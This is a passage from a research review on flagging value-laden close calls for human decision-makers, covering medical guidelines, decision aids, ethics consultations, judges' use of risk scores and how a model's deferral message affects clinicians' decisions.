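Doctors already work with several kinds of flag for decisions that depend on values. One is the *weak recommendation*, also called a conditional recommendation, from GRADE, a system for grading medical guidelines. A guideline panel makes a strong recommendation when nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment, and a weak one when most would want it but many would not. According to the standard GRADE table, reprinted in *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action*, clinicians given a weak recommendation should help each patient reach a decision that fits the patient's own values.

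Some weak recommendations are value-laden close calls. Van der Weijden, Légaré and colleagues (2010), in *How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?*, give the example of warfarin for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Researchers are confident that warfarin prevents strokes and causes bleeding, but patients and doctors still differ over whether to use it.

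However, a close balance of good and harm is only one reason for a weak recommendation. *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines* lists three others: uncertainty about a treatment's effects, uncertainty or variation in what patients want, and doubtful value for money. So the label "weak", like "preference-sensitive", can mean either that values are closely balanced or that evidence is missing. Van der Weijden and colleagues ask whether guidelines should mark every weak recommendation as preference-sensitive, or rank them by how much patients' values differ. They also point out that every medical decision could count as preference-sensitive, because a patient can always refuse treatment.

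### How doctors read a weak recommendation

Many doctors do not recognise the flag. In *Multilayered and digitally structured presentation formats of trustworthy recommendations* (2017), Brandt, Vandvik and colleagues showed physicians in four countries a vitamin D recommendation labelled "2B" and asked what the "2" meant. Only 20 of 154 (13%) knew it meant "weak". Yet 40% said they fully understood the difference between strong and weak recommendations. After a one-slide explanation, 80% said they did, although far fewer answered the second time and nobody tested whether they were right.

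Writing out the word "weak" causes a different problem. In *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals*, staff who treat children with cancer took it to mean "a failure" or "less important", and said they would be less likely to follow the advice. The researchers added a sentence explaining that a weak recommendation suits most patients but may depend on circumstances and values, but this did not help. They then tried a solid circle for strong and a faded one for weak, but most participants found the circles confusing, unnecessary or indistinguishable from bullet points.

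In *Evidence-informed language*, Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries. They asked respondents how they would act on each type of recommendation and how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat.

| Recommendation | Would treat everyone or no one, as advised | Average number treated out of 100 | Standard deviation | Could not give a number |
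|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for | 87% would treat everyone | 88 | 14 | 16% |
| Weak, for | 9% would treat everyone | 46 | 25 | 26% |
| Weak, against | 40% would treat no one | 19 | 22 | 26% |
| Strong, against | 89% would treat no one | 7 | 21 | 16% |

Few respondents took a weak recommendation for a treatment as an order, but many took a weak recommendation against it as one. Among physicians, 44% would then treat no one, even though some patients might want the treatment. The direction matters because a panel facing an exact tie could defend either wording. If physicians did what they said in the survey, they would treat 46 patients in 100 when told "we suggest using this drug" and 19 in 100 when told "we suggest not using it".

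The standard deviation of 25 for a weak recommendation in favour is also a bad sign, because it suggests that much of the variation comes from the doctors. If 46% of patients wanted a treatment and every doctor did what each patient wanted, chance differences between doctors' patients would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 among doctors with 100 patients each. Some of the variation may come from the survey, which named no treatment and described no patients, so respondents could have imagined very different cases. The survey also never offered "ask the patient" as an answer. The nearest option was to treat only "particularly promising cases", which is a medical judgement.

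Doctors want a recommendation even when it is weak. In *Do clinicians want recommendations?*, Neumann, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2018) gave 496 clinicians in ten countries evidence summaries about a treatment, some with a recommendation and some without. Among those who saw weak recommendations, 81% preferred to have one. This preference gives some reason to doubt that flagging a case without offering an answer will make doctors think harder.

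A recommendation can change what clinicians intend to do. When Neumann and colleagues added a strong recommendation to the evidence on a drug for bird flu, the share of clinicians who would suggest the drug rose from 54% to 79%, although their understanding of the evidence did not improve. When they added a weak recommendation to the evidence on wearing compression stockings on long journeys, only 44% of clinicians answered every question about the evidence correctly, compared with 57% of those who saw the evidence alone. The other weak recommendation they tested showed no such difference, so this result could be due to chance.

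Neumann and colleagues did not analyse what clinicians intended to do in the weak cases, because more than one course of action was valid. Their reasoning is sound, but their trial therefore cannot show whether a weak recommendation makes doctors more likely to choose the suggested option. All four of their cases also rested on poor evidence, so we learn more from them about predictive uncertainty than about balanced values.

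### Presenting two options as balanced

A doctor who understands that a choice depends on values still has to explain it without favoring an option. Elwyn and colleagues, who wrote about preference-sensitive decisions in breast cancer, call accepting that the options are balanced one of the most difficult issues in clinical practice, because both doctor and patient have to acknowledge that there is no right answer. Their example is the blood test for prostate cancer. Experts regard it as a choice that depends on the patient's preferences, but neither doctors nor the public treat it that way.

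Before doctors can ask a patient to join a randomised trial, they have to explain that nobody knows which treatment is better. In *Conveying Equipoise during Recruitment for Clinical Trials*, Rooshenas, Elliott and colleagues (2016) interviewed 23 clinicians who were recruiting for six British trials and analysed recordings of 105 of their appointments. All 23 said they intended to present the treatments neutrally, but in 48 of the appointments (46%) they left out the uncertainty or undermined it.

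In nine appointments the clinician openly recommended a treatment, often because the patient seemed unsure or asked for advice. One surgeon had told the interviewer that the choice should be left to the patient, then told a patient, "I might try to steer you in a different direction". Others revealed their view by calling one treatment the "gold standard", or by describing the trial as a test of whether the second treatment was "as good as" the first. In 22 appointments, the clinician never mentioned the uncertainty.

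Thirteen of the 23 clinicians had expressed a preference or a one-sided view during their interviews, and all 13 had trouble conveying balance to patients, compared with three of the other ten. In *The challenge of equipoise in trials with a surgical and non-surgical comparison*, Davies, Beard and colleagues (2021) brought together 26 studies of trials that compared surgery with something else and found the same two problems, doctors' existing preferences and lopsided descriptions.

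These trials concern missing evidence, so their findings apply only partly to close calls about values. A recruiter who recommends a treatment contradicts the reason for the trial. But if a patient has just explained that they dread a stroke far more than a bleed, a doctor who recommends the drug is helping them act on their values. The finding that doctors can slant a description without noticing is more worrying for close calls. A doctor who thinks a stroke is as bad as three bleeds might call the drug "the standard treatment", and a patient who would have weighed the risks differently may never find out that there was a choice.

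### Decision aids

One way to reduce the doctor's influence is to give the patient a *decision aid*, which is a leaflet, video or website that describes the benefits and harms of each option and helps patients work out which of them matter most. Its developer chooses in advance which decision it covers, so everyone facing that decision can use it, including people who would not find the choice close. The patient then decides, usually with a doctor.

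The evidence is much stronger for decision aids than for any other flag of this kind. The most recent review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024). It covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and compares decision aids with usual care, such as general information or nothing. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of their knowledge of the options, and were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician.

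People who used a decision aid were also 75% more likely than those given usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. If 40 in every 100 patients did so with usual care, about 70 would do so with an aid. This is the outcome that matters most for close calls, but only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to the estimate, so Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* rates confidence in it as only moderate.

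The result has other limits. To count, a choice has to be informed as well as consistent with the patient's values, so some of the improvement may come from better knowledge. An aid could also influence the values it helps patients express. Wording swayed people's choices in the earlier lung cancer study, and an aid with slanted wording could change both a patient's stated values and their choice, so that the two still match.

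Stacey and colleagues found no difference in how much people regretted their decisions, but regret is a poor test of a close call. A patient who takes the drug and has a major bleed may regret it bitterly, even if the choice was reasonable and fitted their values.

Decision aids also take little time to use. Consultations in which the patient and doctor used one together lasted 1.5 minutes longer on average. For 1,000 patients, that comes to 25 hours, compared with 167 for the ten-minute reviews in the earlier stroke drug example. If an aid achieved half the benefit of a perfect reviewer, it would take about 21 hours of doctors' time, instead of 70, to prevent the equivalent of one bleed.

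### Ethics consultation in intensive care

Decision aids work best when the patient can read, think and talk. In intensive care the patient is often unconscious, and relatives and doctors may disagree about what to do. Many hospitals have an ethics consultant who can try to help them agree but does not make the decision. The consultant finds out what the patient would have wanted and explains the ethical issues and the law.

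In 2003, Schneiderman and colleagues published a randomised trial of ethics consultations in intensive care. They enrolled 551 adult patients at seven American hospitals. Each patient's treatment had led to a conflict over values or seemed about to, typically over whether to continue life support or switch to comfort care. The researchers offered a consultation in about half of the cases.

Among patients who died in hospital, those in the ethics consultation group averaged 8.7 days there, compared with 11.6 in the other group, according to Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*. They also spent 6.5 days on a ventilator, compared with 8.2. Consultation did not affect the death rate. A second summary, *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004), reports that at least 80% of the patients, relatives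 and staff interviewed afterwards found the consultations helpful, and that outcomes for survivors did not change.

Whether the shorter stays were an improvement depends on the values in dispute. *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of research on the subject, explains that Schneiderman and colleagues called treatment "nonbeneficial" if the patient did not leave hospital alive. But nobody knew in advance who would die, and some families would value three extra days that gave a daughter time to fly home. The trial shows that consultation changed what happened to patients, which most studies of these flags can't show, but it doesn't show that the decisions fitted the patients' values better.

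A smaller randomised study, *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, also found shorter stays in its consultation group and no difference in survival. It had only 62 patients, and doctors or nurses could request a consultation for medical uncertainty as well as for conflicts over values.

In Schneiderman's trial, the trigger was a dispute between people, each of whom may have found the choice easy. It would miss cases where a family and a doctor agree too quickly on a finely balanced choice.

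Some hospitals therefore start consultations without waiting for a dispute. Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, studied a model in which an ethicist joins after a patient has spent five days in intensive care. They chose this trigger because, in their experience, longer stays tend to bring ethical problems. *Do we understand the intervention?* describes how the ethicist then reviews the case and talks to the people involved to find out whether values are at stake. Any hospital computer could apply the five-day rule, but it is a crude filter, and the ethicist still does the harder work of identifying value questions.

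Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan has used a simpler trigger since 2013. It requires an ethics consultation whenever anyone asks to withdraw a patient's life support. In *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 1,150 such patients until 2020. Among those with neurological illnesses, the average time from entering intensive care to the consultation fell from 17 days to 12 over the period. The time from the consultation to withdrawing treatment fell from 5.0 days to 2.6.

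The study had no comparison group, and Taiwan changed its law on end-of-life care in the same year that the policy began, so the policy may not have caused these changes. It is also unclear whether a faster withdrawal is better. It could spare a dying patient some suffering, or leave a family less time to be sure.

The hospital's procedure creates a conflict of roles too. The doctor who leads the consultation team mediates between the family and the medical staff, but can also be one of the two specialists who certify that the patient is terminally ill. A family that disputes the prognosis might reasonably want different people to mediate and to certify.

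Lin and colleagues also report that only about 4% of the patients had written an advance directive, and about 22% had expressed any wishes about care at the end of life. In most cases, relatives had to infer what the patient would have wanted from what they knew of the patient's values.

### Prompts based on the risk of death

Doctors could avoid some of that guesswork by asking patients earlier. A *serious-illness conversation* is a discussion of what a patient wants from their care, ideally held while they are well enough to take part. Some hospitals now use machine learning to decide who should have one. *Patient Identification for Serious Illness Conversations* describes a system that Manz and colleagues tested in cancer clinics and reported on in 2020. An algorithm used each patient's age, illnesses, laboratory results and recent visits to estimate their chance of dying within six months.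 Each week, clinicians could see a list of up to six patients with high predicted risk and appointments the following week, and they chose whom to talk to.

The prompts led to more of these conversations, as intended. To show that the prompts also led to better decisions, researchers would need to check whether patients later received the care they had said they wanted.

This is the closest medicine has come to an automated flag for decisions about values, but the algorithm predicts death and does not estimate how close a choice is. Suppose a patient with a 70% chance of dying within six months decided long ago to stop chemotherapy. The algorithm would put this patient near the top of the list, although the decision is not close. Another patient has a 10% chance of dying and cannot decide whether a few more months of life would be worth permanent numbness in the hands they use to play the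 piano. This patient would probably not be on the list.

Other automated triggers have the same limitation. *Identifying triggers for optimal timing of advance care planning* proposes software that searches family doctors' records for signs that a conversation is due. Some signs, such as breathlessness, general decline and home visits, may justify starting one immediately. For the others, the study suggests that doctors consider a conversation once the total passes 15. Developers have yet to build and test the software. In *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments*, researchers at three Australian hospitals used two checklists to find patients aged 75 or over who were near the end of life.

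Predicted risk is still a sensible reason to start a conversation, because a patient who is likely to die soon may have little time left to say what they want. A system could use predicted risk to identify which patients need to talk soon, along with a test of how close the choice is to identify which decisions their answers could change.

### Too many flags

Any of these flags can fail if doctors see too many of them. People who receive constant warnings start to dismiss them unread, a problem known as *alert fatigue*. It is familiar from the drug-safety warnings in hospital software, most of which doctors override.

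In the earlier clinic where the stroke drug's benefit varied from patient to patient, letting a stroke count as anything from 1 to 3 bleeds flagged 36% of patients. A doctor who saw 30 patients a day would receive about 11 flags, and spending ten minutes on each would take nearly two hours. With a range of 1.4 to 1.6, the doctor would receive one or two flags. Manz and colleagues' trial avoided too many flags by limiting its list to six patients, however many were at high risk.

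Hospitals can count how often doctors prescribe a drug despite a safety warning, but it is harder to notice when doctors ignore a flag about values. A flag that only marks a choice as dependent on the patient makes no recommendation, so there is no override to count. A doctor who clicks it away and prescribes out of habit leaves the same record as one who spent ten minutes finding out what the patient wanted. The survey by Griebenow and colleagues suggests that comparing prescribing rates is one way to tell them apart. If doctors with similar patients prescribe the drug at very different rates, many of them are probably not following their patients' wishes.

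### When patients compete

Decision aids work well because they help the person who has the authority to decide. They lose that advantage when an official has to choose between people. If two patients need the last bed in an intensive care unit, a decision aid might help each of them understand the treatment and conclude that they want it, but the hospital would still have to choose between them.

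An ethics consultation would help more, because a consultant could make sure that the staff considered both patients and treated them by the same standard. But in the trials, consultants helped people agree on the care of one patient. Two families who each want the bed have no common aim, and even if the doctors reach a consensus, the family that loses has not agreed to anything. These studies give good reason to flag a close call to a patient who can decide, and some reason to offer help to relatives who must decide for someone else. They provide almost no evidence about flagging a close call to an official who must weigh one person's interests against another's.

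## What do judges and caseworkers do with risk scores when goals conflict?

The best evidence about how officials weigh one person's interests against another's comes from studies of courts and child-welfare offices. Many of these officials use a *risk score*, which estimates how likely one outcome is, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Their decisions also involve considerations such as the defendant's liberty, deserved punishment, age and family. None of the officials studied received a flag marking a case as morally close, but many had to decide whether those considerations justified an *override*, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation.

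Suppose a tool estimates a 30% chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime, and recommends detention. The judge knows that the defendant is the only carer for two young children, and orders release. The judge may be predicting a lower risk, say 10%, which could be wrong, or may accept the 30% but make a value judgment that the children's needs outweigh it. The court's records look the same in both cases, and researchers can't distinguish them by counting only missed court dates and new crimes.

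### Leniency towards the young in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for certain nonviolent felonies. Defendants with low scores were recommended for *diversion*, a sentence without jail or prison, but judges had the final say. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the tool changed judges' sentencing but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2024) reports that the Virginia judges overrode 57% of the recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it.

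The overrides followed a pattern. Stevenson and Doleac's online appendix (2023) compares defendants who had the same risk score and recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. It also adjusts for differences between judges and for a second risk score that the researchers built.

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter | Young people are less culpable |
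| Female | 12% shorter | Prison may separate a mother from her children |
| Married | 8% shorter | Prison harms a spouse |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter | Poverty may have driven the crime |
| Black | 13% longer | None that a court could defend |

Youth raises a defendant's risk score because young people reoffend more often. Yet courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, since young people are more impulsive and more easily led. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac argue that judges who divert young defendants are probably pursuing a goal that conflicts with locking up the people most likely to reoffend, rather than simply misjudging the risk. If so, earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges make prediction errors.

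The second risk score helps test this explanation. It used more of the court record than the official score did, and it included race. If judges departed from the official score because they learned more about risk from the files, adjusting for the second score should have reduced the differences in the table, but it barely changed them.

The simplest reading is that many judges saw youth as a moral reason for leniency, which the tool's score does not reflect. But they could also have known something that no file recorded, such as how a defendant behaved in court. Or they might have been predicting further ahead than the tool, which estimates the chance of a new felony conviction within three years. A judge may expect most 20-year-olds to have given up crime by 30.

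The other rows are harder to interpret. Leniency towards women might reflect concern for their children, or it might reflect a stereotype. To find out, a researcher would need to know which defendants care for children and whether judges are equally lenient towards fathers who do. The longer sentences for Black defendants are the clearest sign of bias, and they come from the same group of judges who were lenient towards young defendants.

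If judges had followed the tool strictly, incarceration would have fallen, but older defendants would have benefited most. In one of Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, no low-risk defendant goes to jail or prison, and the chance of incarceration falls by about 19 percentage points. In a similar simulation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 30 rises by 9.4 points relative to older ones. The actual relative rise after Virginia introduced the tool was 3.5 points, because judges often declined to follow it.

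These were not value-laden close calls in the strict sense, because the predictions were poor and judges could override them out of distrust rather than mercy. One Virginia judge explained ignoring the scores by saying, "I also don't go to psychics". If a researcher picked one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the first had the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Stevenson and Doleac's own model, which used more data, reached only 59%.

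### When the law allows only one aim

Sentencing judges may consider mercy and what a defendant deserves, but the law often gives bail judges a narrower task. They must release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new crimes, and they may not detain people for other reasons, such as to punish someone who refuses to admit guilt. An override of a risk score that leads to more misconduct is therefore easier to call a mistake in bail decisions than in sentencing.

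In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. When these judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. According to the paper's summary, the other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Discretion therefore improved the decisions of a few judges, which an average across all of them would have hidden.

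Even here, a judge can get worse results than an algorithm while predicting risk just as well. Suppose each would release 80 of 100 defendants. The judge releases ten people with a 30% risk of misconduct (missing court or committing a crime) because they care for children, and detains ten others with a 20% risk, whom the algorithm would have released. On average, one more defendant will commit misconduct under the judge's choices. If the law forbids judges to consider a defendant's children, the judge has exceeded their authority, but may have predicted the risks perfectly.

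Interviews can help explain why judges use risk scores as they do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores. Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) quotes the researcher Esthappan's finding that many judges "deployed their own moral views about specific charges as yardsticks" for deciding whether a score was legitimate. Some judges thought the tools gave too little weight to certain gun charges or a long juvenile record, and too much to an old conviction or a poor education.

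Each of these complaints could be about facts or about values. A judge might believe that people facing gun charges are more dangerous than the tool estimates, which researchers could check, or that gun crime is too serious for release whatever the risk, which is a value judgment they could not check. Judges may not always know which kind of reason they are acting on, particularly since these hearings often last less than five minutes.

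Events that have no bearing on the risk or moral claims of the person in court can also influence judges. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that Angelova and colleagues found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

### Moving the line in Kentucky

Before a judge can act on a risk score, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. Kentucky made that decision separately from the prediction. Judges there had access to risk scores before June 2011, but no advice on how to act on them. A new law then recommended release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate score, meaning below 14 on a scale from 0 to 24. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

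The scoring method stayed the same, so Albright could study the effect of adding a recommendation. The comparison group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%.

Part of that rise might have come from judges who began considering the scores only when the law required it. Albright therefore looked separately at people who were charged with a misdemeanour and had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the score should have added no new information. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

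Choosing 14 as the cut-off was a value judgment. About 90% of defendants scored below it, although judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. With the same predictions, a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, and a cut-off of 2 would have been stricter.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. In the model, a judge compares the expected blame for two choices. For money bail, it is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the blame for detaining them. For release without money bail, it is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame for that misconduct.

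Suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail, and a 20% chance of misconduct if the judge releases them without it. If the judge's blame is 1 for detention and 3 for misconduct, the expected blame is 0.5 for money bail and 0.6 for release, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame for misconduct to 2, the expected blame for release falls to 0.4 and the judge chooses release, even though each option carries the same risks for the defendant and the public as before.

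Fear of blame can lead officials to the same decisions as a moral view would, which is worrying for anyone who wants them to settle close calls by moral reflection. In Kentucky, where bail judges are elected, a judge who acts as if one crime on bail is as bad as three needless detentions might hold that moral view or might be thinking about the next election.

Judges who followed the recommendation may also have had a more respectable reason. They may have been deferring to the state legislature, which issued it and has some authority to say how much risk the public should accept. Albright's data cannot show what the judges were thinking, and some may simply have found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it.

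Black and white defendants were treated differently even when judges received the same recommendation. In the March 2024 version of Albright's paper, release without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants who received the recommendation, but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants in both groups had received similar treatment. Afterwards, a gap appeared between Black and white defendants with the same risk score.

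Most of the gap came from differences between judges. Judges in counties with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the recommendation, the racial gap shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A racial gap can therefore grow even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. An audit that looked for prejudice one judge at a time would miss most of the gap.

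Officials may also rarely use the discretion they have. Hausman reports that officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement almost never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain someone, and suggests that they may have lacked the independence to do so. According to Albright, Hausman also found that the agency's release rate fell by half after the tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing those recommendations may not explain the whole drop. Still, requiring an officer to make the final decision did little to keep the tool from determining policy.

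### Weighing two kinds of mistake

A randomised trial can test more directly whether a score improves judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a Wisconsin trial in which judges received the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not others. The assessment scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then combines these scores with other information, including local tolerance for misconduct, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond. A signature bond releases a defendant who promises to return to court, without requiring payment first.

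Measuring mistakes is hard because nobody knows how a defendant who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants. Judges without the tool give signature bonds to 56 people who behave well and 14 who commit a crime or miss court. Judges with the tool give them to 59 who behave well and 16 who do not. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so judges with the tool must have imposed needless cash bail on about three fewer people. They also gave signature bonds to two more people who committed a crime or missed court.

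Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad needless cash bail is compared with misconduct. The tool helped if they are equally bad, but it did harm if needless bail is only half as bad, because preventing three cases of it then offsets only 1.5 cases of misconduct.

In the actual trial, the tool's recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate. Automatically following the tool would have led to worse decisions than those judges made with or without its advice. The tool also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

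This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, whose algorithm did better than most judges' overrides. The studies involved different places and tools, but the difference between a prediction and a recommendation may explain some of the conflict. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still give bad advice if its cut-off is too strict. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the Wisconsin trial, suggested that the recommendations were needlessly severe unless a jurisdiction considered misconduct sufficiently harmful. A judge who overrode such a tool might be correcting the value judgment behind its cut-off while accepting its predictions.

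More recent work makes the weights explicit. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial of the same tool in Utah to compare the expected utility of judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone. Calculating expected utility requires someone to state how good or bad each result is, so a court that thinks needless detention is worse than the researchers assumed can object to a specific number.

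Seeing a risk score may change how much weight judges give to risk compared with other aims. It had this effect on laypeople in a 2021 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. Professional judges may react differently, but the finding undermines the common assumption that a tool can supply facts without affecting the value judgment. A judge who sees a precise figure for the chance of rearrest, but no figure for how a month in jail would affect the defendant, may start to treat rearrest as the main issue.

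### Leaving the middle to caseworkers

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania comes closest to having a policy of sending difficult cases to people. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, staff must decide whether to investigate the family, and a screening tool gives them a risk score. Extreme scores have a default action, and staff use their own judgment for scores in the middle.

A medium score does not make a case a close call, just as a high predicted risk of death did not make a cancer patient's choice close. Suppose an investigation would prevent serious harm to a child, but would be distressing and intrusive for a family that does not need one. Let *k* be the number of needless investigations that are as bad as one missed case of serious harm, and let *p* be the chance of serious harm. Investigating is better when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/(*k*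 + 1).

If reasonable people put *k* anywhere from 4 to 19, the close calls are families with a risk between 5% and 20%. Suppose an agency instead left staff to decide every case between 30% and 60% because those scores looked moderate. Staff would be deciding cases that the agency should investigate under any reasonable value of *k*. The agency could also automatically decide not to investigate a family with a 10% risk, even though that case is a close call.

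The balance also varies between families with the same score. An investigation may be especially harmful to a parent who has fled an abusive partner and fears losing the children. For another family, a caseworker might solve the problem by arranging heating repairs.

Caseworkers may still be able to add a lot within any band. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, notes from staff discussions suggested that an algorithm had shifted workers' attention to information that complemented its own. The paper's simulations suggest that workers and the algorithm together would be more efficient and equitable than automation.

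That is more encouraging than the findings on bail overrides, and it suggests that a tool can usefully summarise a family's long administrative record while a worker concentrates on what the caller has just described. But this advantage comes from combining information, so it does not show that workers are better than a rule at deciding how many needless investigations are worth one prevented injury, or that two workers would give the same answer.

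### Discretion close to the cut-off

If judges looked carefully at each person, defendants just above and just below a cut-off should usually fare about the same. In Virginia, defendants just above the cut-off for low risk received sentences about 1.75 months longer than those just below it, when the average sentence was 10.7 months. In Kentucky after the 2011 law, defendants just below the cut-off of 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those scoring 14, of whom only 16% were. Part of this difference came from the "high risk" label and from more previous felony convictions above the cut-off, but Albright attributes 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation alone.

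A cutoff that someone else had set therefore influenced many of the judges' decisions in these cases, even though a difference of a point or two on the score is weak evidence about a person. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment tools in courts, concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that researchers still know little about how judges respond to them.

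In Virginia, discretion allowed judges to weigh a relevant consideration, the youth of some defendants, and show them mercy, but it also allowed racial bias. Most of the bail overrides that Angelova and colleagues studied look like noise if preventing misconduct was the only legitimate aim. Courts could limit overrides without losing the mercy toward young defendants if the legislature wrote it into the recommendation, for example by giving people under 23 a more generous cut-off. This is possible because a defendant's age is known before the hearing.

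The case for discretion is stronger when no form records the relevant fact, such as who would look after a defendant's children. Even then, the judge should have to state the reason. Otherwise, reviewers cannot tell whether the judge thought the defendant was less dangerous, gave more weight to the children, or would have done the same for a defendant of another race.

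## How do the flag and the machine's advice change the reviewer's decision?

Judges in Kentucky released more people after the law added a recommendation to the risk scores they could already see. A flag without a recommendation seems less likely to change the reviewer's decision, and most research on deferral assumes that it doesn't. Researchers collect people's unaided decisions and a model's predictions on the same cases, then calculate how well the two would do together if the model deferred some cases to people. The calculation is right only if being told that the model deferred doesn't change what people decide.

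### Doctors who read "the model defers to you"

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. Each clinician read the cases of nine patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

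All the clinicians assessed their first three patients without AI. For the other six, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a model's score for every condition, and 134 to use a version with selective prediction. That version hid all the model's wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" in their place. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so the filter was better than any real system could be.

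The results below cover only the conditions whose predictions the filter would hide.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden, flag shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Got treatment but did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions clearly made the clinicians less accurate. With the flag, accuracy was 7 points lower than without AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose from 31% without AI to 42% with the flag, which was statistically significant. The flag prevented the needless treatments that wrong advice had caused, but clinicians missed as many necessary treatments with the flag as with the wrong advice.

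Jabbour and colleagues describe this as a shift towards undertreatment. But if clinicians had only become more reluctant to treat, they should also have given fewer needless treatments, and that rate barely changed. They may instead have become worse at telling which patients needed treatment. The estimates are too imprecise to show which explanation is right, since the true rate of needless treatment with the flag could be anywhere from 19% to 68%.

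One possible explanation is that clinicians took a missing prediction to mean "no". The researchers tried to prevent this by making each clinician in the flag group confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Another is that a visible score draws attention, so a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may settle on heart failure and think less about pneumonia. Tiredness could also explain some of the missed treatments, because clinicians always reviewed the patients without AI first.

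The second explanation applies only when a flag appears beside other predictions. In Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues' 2022 study of a conservation task, people saw either all of the model's output or none of it. According to Jabbour and colleagues, deferral in that study reduced the harm from inaccurate AI. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues write in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) that the people who saw the model's prediction anchored on it, shifting their own answers towards it. A system that flags a whole decision may therefore distort it less than one that flags only part and scores the rest.

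Familiarity with decision-support software may also help. The flag raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software in their practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

Every case in this study had a correct diagnosis to find, so we can't learn from the results how a flag affects a choice between balanced options. But the results are good reason to doubt that a flag is neutral. A reviewer who sees a flag on a value-laden close call can also infer that the options are nearly balanced, which "the model defers to you" doesn't imply. Some reviewers might then think harder, while others might feel free to pick either option quickly.

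An effect of this kind would be hard to notice. Consider the drug that prevents 20 strokes and causes 30 major bleeds per 1,000 patients. If a flag led doctors to withhold it from an extra 11% of flagged patients, there would be 2.2 more strokes and 3.3 fewer bleeds for every 1,000 flagged patients. If one stroke is as bad as 1.5 bleeds, these cancel out, and a hospital that compared total harm would find no change. But some patients who dreaded a stroke would have missed a drug they wanted because of the flag.

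### A queue that leans one way

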